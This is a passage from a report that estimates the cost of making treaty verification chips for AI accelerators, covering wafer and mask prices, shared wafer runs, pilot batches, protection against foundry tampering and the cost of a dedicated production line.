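Foundries' revenue per wafer is the best current evidence on wafer prices. SMIC, China's largest foundry, took in about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer in the third quarter of 2026, according to the calculation in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the equivalent revenue is about $2,270.

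The figure for UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, is similar. *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產* (黃, 2026) reports revenue of NT$74.24 billion for the same quarter on 1.212 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers. That is NT$61,250 a wafer, or about $2,000 assuming NT$30 to the US dollar.

Both are averages over many products and nodes, so a change in the mix can move them even if prices stay the same. Academic cost models give prices for single nodes, but these are the modellers' inputs rather than invoiced prices. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of chips built from several dies, lists the cost of silicon per square millimetre. The prices in the table are that cost multiplied by the area of a 300 mm wafer.

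| Process node | Price of a 300 mm wafer | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all UMC's nodes | about $2,000 | 2026 | 黃 |
| Average of all SMIC's nodes | about $2,270 | 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| 40 nm | $2,400 | 2025 | *CATCH* |
| 28 nm | $4,500 | 2025 | *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| 12 nm | $4,000 | 2025 | *CATCH* |
| 7 nm | $9,200 | 2025 | *CATCH* |

These figures can't all be right, because a 28 nm wafer should cost less than a 12 nm one. *CATCH*'s own figures suggest about $3,000 at 28 nm. The cautious choice is to keep $4,500 as the central price for the link-speed chip and treat $3,000 as the low end. For 65 nm, $2,500 is a little above what the averages and the 40 nm figure suggest, which leaves some room for price rises. Most factories that make 180 and 130 nm chips use 200 mm wafers, and SMIC's average of about $1,000 is a fair guide to the price of those wafers.

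### Shortages and price rises in 2026

Older factories are filling up. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity and UMC used 92%, and several of UMC's 300 mm factories were full. That spring, the market research firm TrendForce still thought that older 300 mm lines were not in severe shortage (*Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*, 2026).

Much of the new demand comes from the same AI servers that verification modules would monitor. 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026) explains that each high-performance processor needs many cheap chips around it, for example to manage its power supply, and foundries make these on older processes. TSMC, the largest foundry, is cutting its capacity on these processes, so its customers are looking for other foundries.

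Foundries have responded by raising prices. In July, *Nikkei Asia* reported rises of at most 10% for TSMC's 12, 16 and 28 nm processes. By November, chip designers had received notices of increases from 10% to over 20% for 2027, according to *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成* (黃, 2026). *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that UMC's chief executive, Jason Wang, expects the company's average price to rise by about 10% that year. The largest reported increase is 40%, at the smaller Taiwanese foundry Powerchip.

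None of this changes the price of a module much. A 20% rise would add 21 cents to the small security chip and $1.56 to the link-speed chip, and a 40% rise would add 41 cents and $3.13.

Getting wafers at all could be a bigger problem. The 17,400 wafers a year for link-speed chips are only about 0.4% of what UMC ships, but in a shortage a foundry supplies its large and long-standing customers first. Liu (2026), in *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*, found that industry sources generally expect the current shortage to last longer than the one that followed the Covid-19 pandemic. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) adds that some of TSMC's customers might have to pay in advance. Governments backing an agreement could afford to prepay, since a full year of wafers for the link-speed chip costs $78 million.

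The chosen foundry could also close the process while the treaty chip is still needed. The chip might stay in production for a decade or more, and TrendForce expects TSMC's cuts to older capacity to take only one to three years. Moving to another foundry would require new masks and probably some redesign, because design rules differ between factories even at the same node. TrendForce says a new product typically takes nearly a year to go from finished design to mass production.

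### Cost per chip at different volumes

The table combines these prices with the yields calculated earlier, about 2,420 good small chips or 576 good link-speed chips per wafer. The processed silicon costs $1.03 for a small security chip and $7.81 for a link-speed chip. The totals cover only masks and wafers; design, certification, packaging and testing cost extra.

| Chips made from one mask set | Small security chip: masks per chip | Small security chip: masks and silicon (range) | Link-speed chip: masks per chip | Link-speed chip: masks and silicon (range) |
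|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50 | $51 ($41–151) | $200 | $208 ($105–309) |
| 100,000 | $5 | $6.03 ($4.83–16.24) | $20 | $27.81 ($15.21–39.38) |
| 1 million | $0.50 | $1.53 ($1.23–2.74) | $2 | $9.81 ($6.21–12.38) |
| 10 million | $0.05 | $1.08 ($0.87–1.39) | $0.20 | $8.01 ($5.31–9.68) |

The ranges use the low and high mask prices above and wafer prices of $2,000–3,000 for the small chip and $3,000–5,400 for the link-speed chip. The highest wafer price is 20% above the central one.

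The masks' share of the total cost falls from almost all of it at 10,000 chips to almost none at 10 million. Masks make up half the cost at around 480,000 small security chips or 260,000 link-speed chips, and beyond that it hardly matters which mask price is right. Even the 2007 price of $1.5 million, which adds $150 per chip at 10,000 chips, adds only 15 cents per chip at 10 million.

The totals for 10,000 chips are slightly too low, because foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25 and 10,000 small security chips need only five wafers. A buyer who had to pay for a full lot would spend about $6 on silicon per chip instead of $1, unless the other 50,000 chips could also be used under the agreement. For the link-speed chip, silicon would rise from about $8 to $11 per chip.

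At the reference demand of 10 million chips a year, masks and wafers together cost about $11 million in the first year for the small security chip and $80 million for the link-speed chip. These are 0.005% and 0.04% of the roughly $200 billion the world spends on accelerators each year. Accelerators already shipped need a one-time batch of 20 million more chips, which adds $21 million in wafer costs for the security chip or $156 million for the link-speed chip. This batch needs no new masks if the same design fits.

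A lower yield could raise the second figure. At the pessimistic yield of 66%, the silicon in each good link-speed chip would cost $10.71 instead of $7.81, bringing the annual wafer bill to $107 million.

Volume affects the cost per wafer more on newer processes. *DCRA* (2023), a proposal for a processor built from many identical dies, uses an estimate that a wafer, including masks, costs 18 times as much in a run of 100 wafers as in a run of 100,000. At the prices used here, the ratio is about 5 for the link-speed chip and 3 for the small security chip. A ratio of 18 would fit a 7 nm design with $9,200 wafers and a $16 million mask set.

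### Would an older process be cheaper?

Tekmos argues that most custom chips should be made at 180 or 110 nm. In its example, a design with 2 million logic gates costs $12.50 a chip at 180 nm and $11.10 at 65 nm. The 65 nm masks cost $365,000 more, which pays for itself only after about 260,000 chips.

For the small security chip, 180 nm loses its cost advantage at a lower volume. If circuit area scales with the square of the nominal node size, the chip would grow from 25 square millimetres at 65 nm to about 190 at 180 nm. A 200 mm wafer would hold around 119 good chips at 90% yield. At $1,008 a wafer, each chip would cost about $8.50, roughly eight times as much as at 65 nm. The cheaper masks offset this difference only in runs of up to about 62,000 chips.

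At 10 million chips a year, going back to 180 nm would save less than half a million dollars on masks but add about $75 million a year in wafer costs. At 130 nm, the silicon would cost about $4 a chip, or $31 million a year more than at 65 nm. Governments might pay these sums if the larger circuits, which are easier to scan, made inspection more convincing. However, they would need 200 mm wafers, and demand for power chips has strained 200 mm production more than any other part of the industry.

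Fewer manufacturing processes are suitable for the link-speed chip. Tekmos notes that a PCIe Gen 4 connection already requires 28 nm, so an older process would probably be too slow, whatever it cost.

### Failed versions and yearly redesigns

Chips often have faults that nobody finds until the first wafers come back. The designers then correct the faults, order new masks for the affected layers and run more wafers. SemiAnalysis reports that each round takes a few months, and gives two extreme examples from Intel. The server processor Ice Lake went through six revisions before it shipped, and its successor, Sapphire Rapids, was on its twelfth version in mid-2022 and still not ready for volume production. Nvidia, which simulates its designs very thoroughly before making them, often takes less than a year.

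At worst, a correction needs a complete new mask set, which costs the same as the masks in the table, $500,000 for the small security chip or $2 million for the link-speed chip. One failed version would then add $50 or $200 per chip over 10,000 chips, but 5 or 20 cents over 10 million. A trial lot of 25 wafers would cost another $62,500 or $112,500. Even if the link-speed chip needed 12 complete mask sets, one for each version Sapphire Rapids had gone through, the masks would cost $24 million, or $2.40 per chip over 10 million chips.

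Delay could do more damage. If a correction took four months, then at the reference rate about 3.3 million accelerators would ship without modules, and technicians would have to fit the modules later. The negotiators would also have to decide whether those accelerators could run in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to spend heavily on checking the design before ordering any masks. AnySilicon's *28nm Wafer & MPW Cost Explained* gives similar advice for commercial projects and warns that mistakes become much more expensive at 28 nm.

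The worst time to find a fault is after the chips are in service. If software couldn't fix it, replacing 10 million chips would take about $10 million of wafers for the small security chip and $78 million for the link-speed chip, and someone would have to open all the servers. Security chips are particularly at risk. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350, a cheap controller chip with several defences against tampering. Several researchers succeeded, and the company released a revised chip in 2025.

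A redesign every year might be necessary to keep up with new accelerators and attacks. Over five years, that would require five mask sets instead of one. At 10 million chips a year, the four extra sets would cost a total of $2 million for the small security chip and $8 million for the link-speed chip, or 4 and 16 cents a chip. At 10,000 chips a year, they would cost $40 and $160 a chip.

Every new version also needs fresh design work and certification, and both sides' inspectors would need new reference images to compare with the chips they take apart. Those costs, rather than the cost of the masks, are the reason to keep one design for as long as possible. A state that wanted to slip in a hidden change would probably prefer frequent redesigns.

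### Chips already on sale

The prices of products with similar functions offer a check on these figures. The prices below are approximate and date from the first half of the 2020s, but they are accurate enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

The small security chip most closely resembles the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys in personal computers and signs records of what software they started. Manufacturers sell some 250 million PCs a year. Many now have this function inside the main processor, so fewer separate TPMs are sold, though probably still well above 10 million a year. Distributors charge roughly $1–5 per TPM, depending on the quantity. In a run of 10 million, masks and silicon for the small security chip cost $1.08 per chip, and the total remains well within that range after packaging and testing.

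Smart-card chips, which protect bank cards, passports and phone SIMs, are cheaper still. The industry ships billions of them, and the simpler ones cost well under a dollar because they are so small. At 90% yield on a $2,500 wafer, a 5 square millimetre chip uses about 20 cents of silicon, a fifth as much as the 25 square millimetre chip. If a smart card's abilities were enough for an agreement, the cost of silicon would be negligible.

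OpenTitan may be the most useful model for a treaty, because anyone can examine its published design. Google, the British non-profit lowRISC and other partners developed it, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began making production chips in 2025. Unit prices and volumes are not public, so the chip is better evidence that companies can manufacture an open security chip than of what one costs.

The RP2350's die is about 5.3 square millimetres at 40 nm, so its silicon costs 18 cents at *CATCH*'s price, before any allowance for faulty dies. Raspberry Pi sells the chip for about 80 cents in bulk, and the other 62 cents cover packaging, testing, development, distribution and profit. Security chips in general therefore seem to sell for a few times the cost of their silicon.

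The gap is much wider for the link-speed chip. The most similar chips are the processors on high-speed network cards. A 100-gigabit card typically sells for several hundred dollars and a 400-gigabit card for $1,500 or more. A smart network card, which has its own general-purpose processor and can inspect or encrypt traffic, sells for perhaps $2,000–4,000. If the main chip on one of the faster cards measures 200 square millimetres at 7 nm, its silicon would cost about $26 by *CATCH*'s figure, or 1–2% of the card's price.

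Low volume doesn't explain such prices. An H100 server has about one high-speed card per accelerator, so manufacturers probably already make millions of these cards. The price also covers the circuit board, memory, connectors and years of software development, plus a large profit, since few companies can make the fastest cards. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes a smaller mark-up. Its chips would cost $89 or $190 each to make in runs of 100,000 and would sell for $200–500, two to three times as much.

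If the governments ordered link-speed modules from a network-card company, they could therefore pay hundreds of dollars for a chip with $8 of silicon in it. The company would also have unusual bargaining power, because accelerators couldn't legally run without its product. The governments could avoid most of the mark-up by owning the design, buying wafers directly from the foundry and paying other firms a fee for packaging and software. Cloud companies already do something like this. Amazon, for example, designs the Nitro chips that handle networking and security in its servers, and pays outside factories to make them.

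### One foundry, one bloc

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that a foundry has to obey the government of the country it is in, and often other governments too. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC, in Taiwan, from making chips for Huawei with export rules that covered foreign factories using American equipment. If the treaty's only foundry were TSMC or UMC, China could expect the United States to have some control over the supply. The United States would have the same worry about China if the foundry were SMIC.

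The industry is dividing along these lines. TrendForce describes separate supply chains forming for customers who want production out of China and customers who want it back there. SMIC earned 90.8% of its revenue from Chinese customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. American customers still accounted for 7.8%, or about $250 million, so trade continues in ordinary chips such as power controllers, which buyers don't rely on to expose Chinese cheating.

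A factory in a third country, such as the one UMC is expanding in Singapore, might be easier for both sides to accept. The UMC factory would still belong to a Taiwanese company and contain American equipment, so its neutral location would only partly solve the problem.

The foundry's government could cut off supply or tamper with the chips. Protection against a cut-off is cheap. A reserve of 10 million small security chips costs about $10 million in wafers, and one of 10 million link-speed chips costs $78 million. Each side could hold half the reserve under joint seal. The reserve would give everyone around a year to find another foundry, but TrendForce says a new product takes about that long to reach mass production, so a somewhat larger reserve would be wise. The agreement would also need to exempt the modules from export controls, since a licensing office could otherwise stop deliveries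 without openly breaking the treaty.

Tampering is harder to rule out. Both sides would need the complete design files and the right to compare the finished masks with them. They would keep the masks under joint seal between production runs. Inspectors would choose chips at random after packaging, so the foundry could not predict which ones they would examine. Destroying 320,000 chips a year for inspection would cost about $330,000 in silicon for the small security chip and $2.5 million for the link-speed chip. The chips should also generate their secret keys after delivery, so the factory never has a copy.

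A commercial foundry may refuse part of this because its other customers pay it to protect their designs and would object to foreign inspectors walking past their wafers. Inspectors would then have to rely mostly on the masks and the finished chips, which may not be enough, judging by Ilhan and colleagues' survey. A state that found the remaining risk unacceptable could ask for a second mask set in its own factory. The second set would cost only about $500,000 for the small security chip or $2 million for the link-speed chip.

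## Shared wafer runs for small batches

The parties to an agreement would need a few hundred test chips long before they needed ten million modules, so that engineers could look for faults and each side could practise taking the chips apart. Buying a full mask set for so few chips would be wasteful, because the buyer would use almost none of its capacity. The usual alternative is a shared wafer run, also called a shuttle or multi-project wafer, in which several customers put their designs on one mask set and split the cost.

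### How a shared run works

Printing machines expose a wafer one rectangle at a time, repeating the same pattern across it. The rectangle typically measures about 20 by 20 mm, according to Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, and organisers sell it in smaller blocks, often 5 by 5 mm. A customer with one block gets one chip from each repeat. The formula for dies per wafer gives about 143 rectangles on a 300 mm wafer and about 56 on a 200 mm wafer. Muse Semiconductor, a US broker for TSMC's runs, delivers 100 chips from the larger wafers and 40 from the smaller ones, which leaves some margin for losses.

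Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) allows a little over six months from the booking deadline to delivery for the April run at 65 nm, including ten weeks in the factory. Customers had to book by 23 December, sign the order by 20 February, send a trial layout by 25 March and send the final one by 19 April. The designs went to the factory two days later, and the chips were due on 3 July. The 28 nm runs take about twelve weeks in the factory, and an order of more than 200 chips can add one to three weeks.

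Two features of this process would make treaty inspections harder. Many designs contain ready-made blocks, such as memories, from other companies, and TSMC's staff can insert these after the customer has sent its layout. Inspectors would need the merged file, because the customer's own file doesn't describe the whole chip. The masks also carry other customers' confidential designs, so the foundry is unlikely to let anyone examine a complete mask.

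### Prices and schedules

CMC Microsystems, a Canadian organisation that arranges chipmaking for researchers and companies, lists prices for the more advanced processes in *FAB Technologies*. Europractice lists prices for X-FAB, a European foundry that specialises in older processes, and for IHP, a German research institute with its own 130 nm line. The cheapest offer is from wafer.space, a Singapore company whose customers include hobbyists and universities, and its terms are in *GF180MCU Run 3*. The table combines these prices with Muse's delivery quantities for TSMC and the run dates for 2026.

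| Process | Standard price | Smallest area | Chips delivered | Runs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, 180 nm | $8,000 for 20 mm² | 4.9 mm² ($3,000) | 1,000 | 2 |
| X-FAB, 180 nm | €1,126 per mm² | 10 mm² | 50 | 4 |
| IHP, 130 nm | €4,500 per mm² | 0.8 mm² | 40 | 3 |
| TSMC, 65 nm | $8,324 per mm² | 1 mm² | 100 | 7 |
| TSMC, 28 nm | $19,806 per mm² | 1 mm² | 100 | 8 |

IHP also holds cheaper runs for customers who publish their designs, at €1,000–1,500 per square millimetre for 20 chips. Publishing might be acceptable for a treaty chip, since both sides would see the design anyway. IHP quotes about six months for its basic process and eight for one with faster transistors. But Tiny Tapeout, a project that packs hundreds of tiny designs into a single chip, lists eleven months from closing date to chip delivery for both of its 2025 IHP batches.

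### The first hundred chips

At TSMC's 65 nm price, the small security chip, with an area of 25 square millimetres, costs $208,100 for 100 chips, or $2,081 each. UMC's 65 nm process could be cheaper. Europractice sells it in blocks of 4 by 4 mm at €43,750 each. A 5 by 5 mm chip would need four blocks, but a chip of the same area just under 4 mm wide would fit in two. Two blocks cost €87,500, or about $101,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

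The link-speed chip is four times as large and uses a process that costs more than twice as much per square millimetre. A batch would cost $1.98 million at TSMC, or $19,806 a chip. GlobalFoundries' 28 nm process costs $12,093 per square millimetre on the CMC list, which would reduce the total to $1.21 million. The chips usually arrive untested, so at 90% yield each working chip costs 11% more than these figures.

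Tekmos's 2016 rule of thumb is that a block on a shared run costs about an eighth of the combined cost of a mask set and one lot of wafers. By that rule, space for the small security chip would cost $70,000, and the four blocks for the link-speed chip would cost $1.06 million. Current list prices are up to three times as high. The rule may be out of date, and organisers also have to cover the cost of unsold space and of checking many designs.

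The price of a shared run rises in proportion to chip area, so a large enough chip is cheaper on its own masks from the start. The link-speed chip is about that large. At the prices assumed earlier, a full 28 nm mask set and one 25-wafer lot cost about $2.11 million, only 7% more than the shared run at TSMC, and yield 14,400 working chips instead of about 90. The masks may cost less than assumed. Wong and Omid-Zohoor (2026), in *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle*, put a full TSMC set at just over $1.1 million. They are organising a run for a US research consortium, which will pay for the masks and divide them among 20 to 25 projects. Blocks are typically at most about 4 by 4 mm, a sixth of the area of the link-speed chip.

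### Extra wafers, multi-layer masks and the break-even point

A customer who needs more than 100 chips can ask the foundry to run extra wafers with the same shared masks. Muse takes orders for additional chips in any multiple of 100 before the design goes to the factory. After that, the minimum at 65 nm is 300 chips, and the offer ends six months after the first delivery. If each extra wafer yields 100 chips and costs the normal wafer price, an additional small security chip costs $25 and an additional link-speed chip $45. Brokers probably charge more, but the few published prices are close. X-FAB's extra chips cost €25 each through Europractice, with a limit of 50, and in 2021 the US company Efabless offered 1,000 extra chips at $20 each. A small security chip made on an unshared wafer costs only about $1, because the buyer can use the whole wafer.

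Multi-layer masks are a middle option between a shared run and a full mask set. Normally each of a chip's dozens of layers has its own mask. Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* describes dividing each mask into quarters and drawing a different layer of the same design in each. The factory uses the mask four times, exposing a different quarter each time. This reduces the number of masks by 75% but their total cost by only about 60%, because some layers need finer and more expensive masks than others.

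But printing takes four times as long because each exposure covers only a quarter of the normal area. Tekmos warns that this raises the price of each wafer and that large foundries may refuse the work. X-FAB's *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon* rules out volume production with such masks, while Europractice says customers can use them for small production runs under certain conditions. Europractice names four suppliers, of which only GlobalFoundries has a 28 nm process. The masks are attractive for an agreement because they hold only one customer's design, so inspectors could examine all of them. The customer also chooses the date of the run and can pause production to revise a mask.

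The next table compares the total cost of masks and wafers for the three methods, using TSMC's prices for shared runs. It assumes that multi-layer masks cost 40% as much as a full set, that the slower printing doubles the wafer price, and that a buyer with its own masks pays for at least 25 wafers.

| Chips | Small security chip: shared | Small security chip: multi-layer | Small security chip: full set | Link-speed chip: shared | Link-speed chip: multi-layer | Link-speed chip: full set |
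|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $208,000 | $325,000 | $563,000 | $1.98 million | $1.03 million | $2.11 million |
| 1,000 | $231,000 | $325,000 | $563,000 | $2.02 million | $1.03 million | $2.11 million |
| 10,000 | $456,000 | $325,000 | $563,000 | $2.43 million | $1.03 million | $2.11 million |
| 100,000 | $2.71 million | $410,000 | $605,000 | $6.48 million | $2.37 million | $2.78 million |

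For the small security chip, a full mask set becomes cheaper than a shared run at about 14,300 chips. With UMC's lower price for the first run, the break-even rises to about 18,600. If the organiser won't sell extra wafers, the buyer must pay for a new run every 100 chips, and the full set is cheaper by the third run. For the link-speed chip, the full set becomes cheaper at about 3,000 chips if extra wafers are available, and at the second run if they aren't. At the consortium's mask price, the full set is cheaper even for the first 100 chips.

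Where a foundry offers multi-layer masks, they are the cheapest way to make about 4,800 to 290,000 small security chips, or up to about 154,000 link-speed chips. Tekmos puts the upper limit much lower, at 35 wafers, or about 85,000 small security chips or 20,000 link-speed chips. But Tekmos favours older processes, where masks are cheaper and there is less to save. The upper limit is therefore quite uncertain, but both estimates are well below ten million chips.

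### Too few runs for millions of chips

Supplying ten million modules a year in batches of 100 would take 100,000 runs. At TSMC's list prices, those runs would cost about $21 billion for the small security chip and $198 billion for the link-speed chip, about as much as the world spends on accelerators.

There are too few shared runs to meet demand at any price. Europractice's seven TSMC runs at 65 nm would deliver 700 chips a year, so meeting one year's demand would take about 14,000 years. TSMC's *CyberShuttle* advertises up to ten runs a month across all its processes. Even if every run carried the treaty chip, the total would be 12,000 chips a year, and they can't all carry it because each process needs a different layout. Many of these runs also sell out, and Europractice sometimes keeps a waiting list.

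Buying more area or more wafers helps only up to a point. A customer could fill the whole 20 by 20 mm rectangle with 16 copies of the small security chip, but would then be buying a full mask set at several times the normal price. Buying extra wafers with 100 chips each would take 100,000 wafers a year, while dedicated masks would take 4,100 wafers for small security chips or 17,400 for link-speed chips. The factory would also make other customers' chips on each shared wafer and then throw them away.

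Efabless offered shared production of up to 100,000 chips, more than most organisers did. It planned to use 200 to 400 wafers for an order of that size and a dedicated mask set for orders of a million chips or more.

### What happened when Efabless closed

A customer on a shared run depends on the organiser as well as the foundry. Efabless sold places on runs at SkyWater, a US foundry with an openly documented 130 nm process. Halfacree reported in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that Efabless shut down with immediate effect in early 2025, blaming "funding challenges" in a notice.

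Tiny Tapeout was one of the customers. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* explains that one batch of chips, with 135 designs, was waiting for packaging at the time, and a second, with 369, was still in SkyWater's factory. Tiny Tapeout promised refunds if it couldn't deliver, and halted a third batch that was still open for submissions.

ChipFoundry, a new company that took over the SkyWater runs, acquired the first batch. Tiny Tapeout (2025) told customers that 200 of its chips had arrived in September 2025, after "a long period of uncertainty". That was nearly 13 months after the batch closed, about twice as long as each of the previous four batches took. The second batch still has no delivery date, and Tiny Tapeout cancelled the third.

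Customers could move their designs elsewhere, but on worse terms. Tiny Tapeout put most of the digital designs on an IHP run in April 2025. The German government had paid for that run on condition that nobody sold the chips or sent them outside the EU and Switzerland, so customers could only borrow them, for up to two years. A run organised by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, supplied 40 bare chips per slot, which was not enough for everyone. ChipFoundry restarted regular runs in September 2025, but Tiny Tapeout warned that each would go ahead only if customers filled at least half the places.

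An agreement could probably tolerate a year's delay to its test chips, but losing custody of them would be a more serious problem. Tiny Tapeout's chips were out of its hands for months while others decided what would happen to them. If the same thing happened to treaty chips, neither side could rule out tampering, and the batch would have to be scrapped. Governments that can meet a large foundry's terms can avoid most of this risk by dealing directly with the foundry.

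### Prototypes and chips to take apart

Shared runs are most useful for finding mistakes before anyone orders a full mask set. If the first version of the small security chip had a fault that required all new masks, the buyer would lose about $563,000 in masks and wafers. Testing the design on a shared run first costs $208,000, so it saves money on average if the chance of such a fault is above 37%, or 18% at UMC's price. The test adds about six months, though a faulty mask set would also cause a delay.

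Testing the whole link-speed chip on a shared run makes little sense, since the run costs about as much as the production masks. The designers could instead test the chip's main parts on a smaller chip of 16 square millimetres, which would cost $317,000 at TSMC. For example, testing one or two of the link-speed chip's identical encryption engines would reveal most faults in the engine itself, though faults in how the engines share data would show up only in the complete chip.

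Inspectors also need chips to practise on, and the conditions attached to subsidised runs can make these harder to supply. The consortium's 28 nm run is open only to US organisations, and its chips may not leave the US. The run's private format would suit an agreement better than these restrictions would. Two governments could buy a full 65 nm mask set, fill it with 16 versions of the small security chip, and get more than 3,000 of each from one lot of wafers, at about $35,000 per version. To measure how well inspection works, each side could secretly alter some of the versions and see whether the other side's inspectors found the changes.

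### A pilot of 1,000 modules

A first pilot might fit modules to 1,000 accelerators in one data centre, in 125 servers of eight. Ordering 1,300 chips would give about 1,170 working ones at 90% yield. That is enough for the 1,000 accelerators, 100 chips for inspectors to take apart (50 for each side), and 70 spares.

| How the pilot's chips are made | Cost of masks and wafers | Cost per installed module |
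|---|---|---|
| Small security chip, shared run at TSMC | $238,000 | $238 |
| Small security chip, shared run at UMC | $131,000 | $131 |
| Link-speed chip, shared run at TSMC | $2.03 million | $2,035 |
| Link-speed chip, multi-layer masks | $1.03 million | $1,025 |
| Link-speed chip, full mask set | $2.11 million | $2,113 |

The small security chip would add less than 1% to the $30 million price of 1,000 H100s. A pilot of the link-speed chip would add 3–7%. A full mask set for the link-speed chip costs slightly more than a shared run, but it leaves about 13,000 spare chips, and the same masks could be used for production if the design worked.

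A pilot with a simpler chip would be much cheaper. Two wafer.space slots would provide 2,000 chips of 20 square millimetres each for $16,000, and mounting them on small circuit boards would cost another $3,000, bringing the total to less than the price of one H100. By the density figures used earlier, the usable part of each chip would hold around 4 million transistors at 180 nm, compared with 60 million in the small security chip. The chip could probably sign simple records, since one customer on the company's first run fitted a processor that can run Linux into a slot. The pilot could test how technicians install modules, how often the modules fail and whether the two sides can agree on inspection procedures, but not the final chip's defences.

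The company's runs take about as long as TSMC's. The company's first run closed in November 2025, and the wafers arrived in May 2026 after 12 weeks in the factory (Ansell, 2026, *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*).

If inspectors can recognise an alteration, taking apart 100 chips gives them a 99% chance of finding it when it is in one chip in 20, but only about a 10% chance when it is in one chip in 1,000. An alteration in the masks is easier to catch, because it appears in every chip.

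If production later moves to a full mask set, the inspectors have to start again. The foundry makes new masks, and someone could add an alteration then that wasn't in the pilot's chips, so clean scans from the pilot don't show that the production chips are clean. The same applies to a move from multi-layer masks to a full set. The engineers' test results carry over as long as the design stays the same, and inspectors can keep using the agreed design files as their reference.

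## A production line reserved for treaty chips

A line that makes only treaty chips has no other customers whose designs need protecting, so inspectors can go anywhere and cameras can run all year. Fewer people pass through it, and both sides can vet all of them. Cheating is also easier to spot, because every machine should use the same settings every week and any change should appear in its logs.

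*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a detailed plan for supervising production. Where feasible, the machines would accept only the agreed design, and loading a different one would require approval from an international body. One person from each major bloc would be in the plant at all times. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen test sites that the manufacturer doesn't run. Buyers would receive random assortments, so that an attacker who slipped in a bad batch couldn't buy the whole batch. The overseers would also pay outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the process.

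The plan includes extensive tests on about one in 1,000 finished devices, or 10,000 a year at the reference demand. If 1,000 chips have been altered, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and if 3,000 have, the chance is 95%. Sampling at this rate is useful against a state that needs many altered chips for a large secret data centre, but not against a thief who needs only one compromised device to steal an AI model.

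Most of these measures would also work, though less neatly, in a factory with other customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that even an imperfect version of them would probably stop production from being the weakest link. Governments may therefore not need their own plant, and whether they want one depends partly on its cost.

### What recent plants cost

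TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is a joint venture with Sony and other companies. TSMC first announced a cost of about $7 billion and a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, then enlarged the plan and added a newer process, according to TSMC's *DENSO to Take Minority Stake in JASM* (2022). TSMC expected total investment in its joint venture in Dresden, Germany, to exceed €10 billion.

SMIC's plants are cheaper. Caixin's *Chipmaker SMIC Inks Deal With Shanghai for $8.8 Billion Factory* (2021) reports the plan for a very large plant in Shanghai, and SMIC's *Entering into of Cooperation Framework Agreement* (2021) gives figures for a smaller one in Shenzhen. All the costs in the table come from announcements, so the final costs may differ.

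| Plant | Finest process | Announced cost | Wafers a month | Cost per wafer of monthly capacity | Share needed for the link-speed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first plan | 22 nm | $7 billion | 45,000 | $156,000 | 3.2% |
| Kumamoto, enlarged plan | 12 nm | $8.6 billion | 55,000 | $156,000 | 2.6% |
| Dresden | 12 nm | $11.5 billion (at $1.15 to the euro) | 40,000 | $288,000 | 3.6% |
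| SMIC Shanghai | 28 nm | $8.87 billion | 100,000 | $89,000 | 1.5% |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 28 nm | $2.35 billion | 40,000 | $59,000 | 3.6% |

The Dresden plant costs nearly five times as much as the Shenzhen one for the same number of wafers. Part of the gap comes from Dresden's newer process, and building in Germany is probably more expensive. The Shenzhen figure may also leave out things SMIC had already paid for, because SMIC described it as new investment and already had a factory in the city.

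All of these plants are far larger than needed. The reference demand is about 345 wafers a month for the small security chip and 1,450 for the link-speed chip. At its planned output of 480,000 wafers a year, the Dresden plant would make a year's supply of the small security chip in three days, or of the link-speed chip in 13 days.

### Why plants don't shrink in proportion

The enlarged Kumamoto plan costs almost exactly as much per wafer of monthly capacity as the first one, about $156,000. A plant for 1,450 wafers a month would almost certainly cost much more than the $226 million this rate implies, because every step in the process needs at least one machine, however few wafers pass through it.

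The scanners that print the circuit patterns are an example. Suppose the link-speed chip has 40 printed layers, so that 1,450 wafers need 58,000 exposures a month. One scanner that prints 150 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time could handle this, since it can do over 75,000 a month. But chipmakers print coarse and fine layers on different scanners, and a 28 nm process typically uses three kinds. Each kind needs a backup, because the whole line would stop if the only machine of one kind broke down. The line would then have six scanners for a workload that one could handle. For the small security chip, which might have 30 layers, the workload would be a seventh of one scanner's capacity.

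The same goes for the machines that etch, clean, heat, coat, polish and measure the wafers. If a line needed 100 kinds of machine at an average of $5 million each, with backups for half of them, the equipment would cost $750 million. The building, its air filtration, and its water and gas supplies might cost another $750 million. On these assumptions, the smallest practical new line would cost about $1.5 billion, whether it made 345 wafers a month or several thousand. This is a rough guess, but it seems reasonable compared with the $2.35 billion for Shenzhen.

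Equipment makers could in principle reduce the minimum. Semiconductor Digest's *Japan explores the minifab manufacturing model* says they have generally designed their machines for high-volume production, but it describes an alternative in which some machines carry out several successive steps in the same chamber, so a small plant needs fewer machines. Whoever builds a treaty line would have to pay for developing such machines or buy the ones already on the market.

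Staff numbers don't shrink in proportion either, because someone has to be able to repair each kind of machine and the work goes on around the clock.

### The cost per module

A $5 billion plant written off over ten years costs $500 million a year, or $50 per module at 10 million modules a year. The next table varies the plant's cost, the number of modules and the write-off period. It leaves out interest and running costs.

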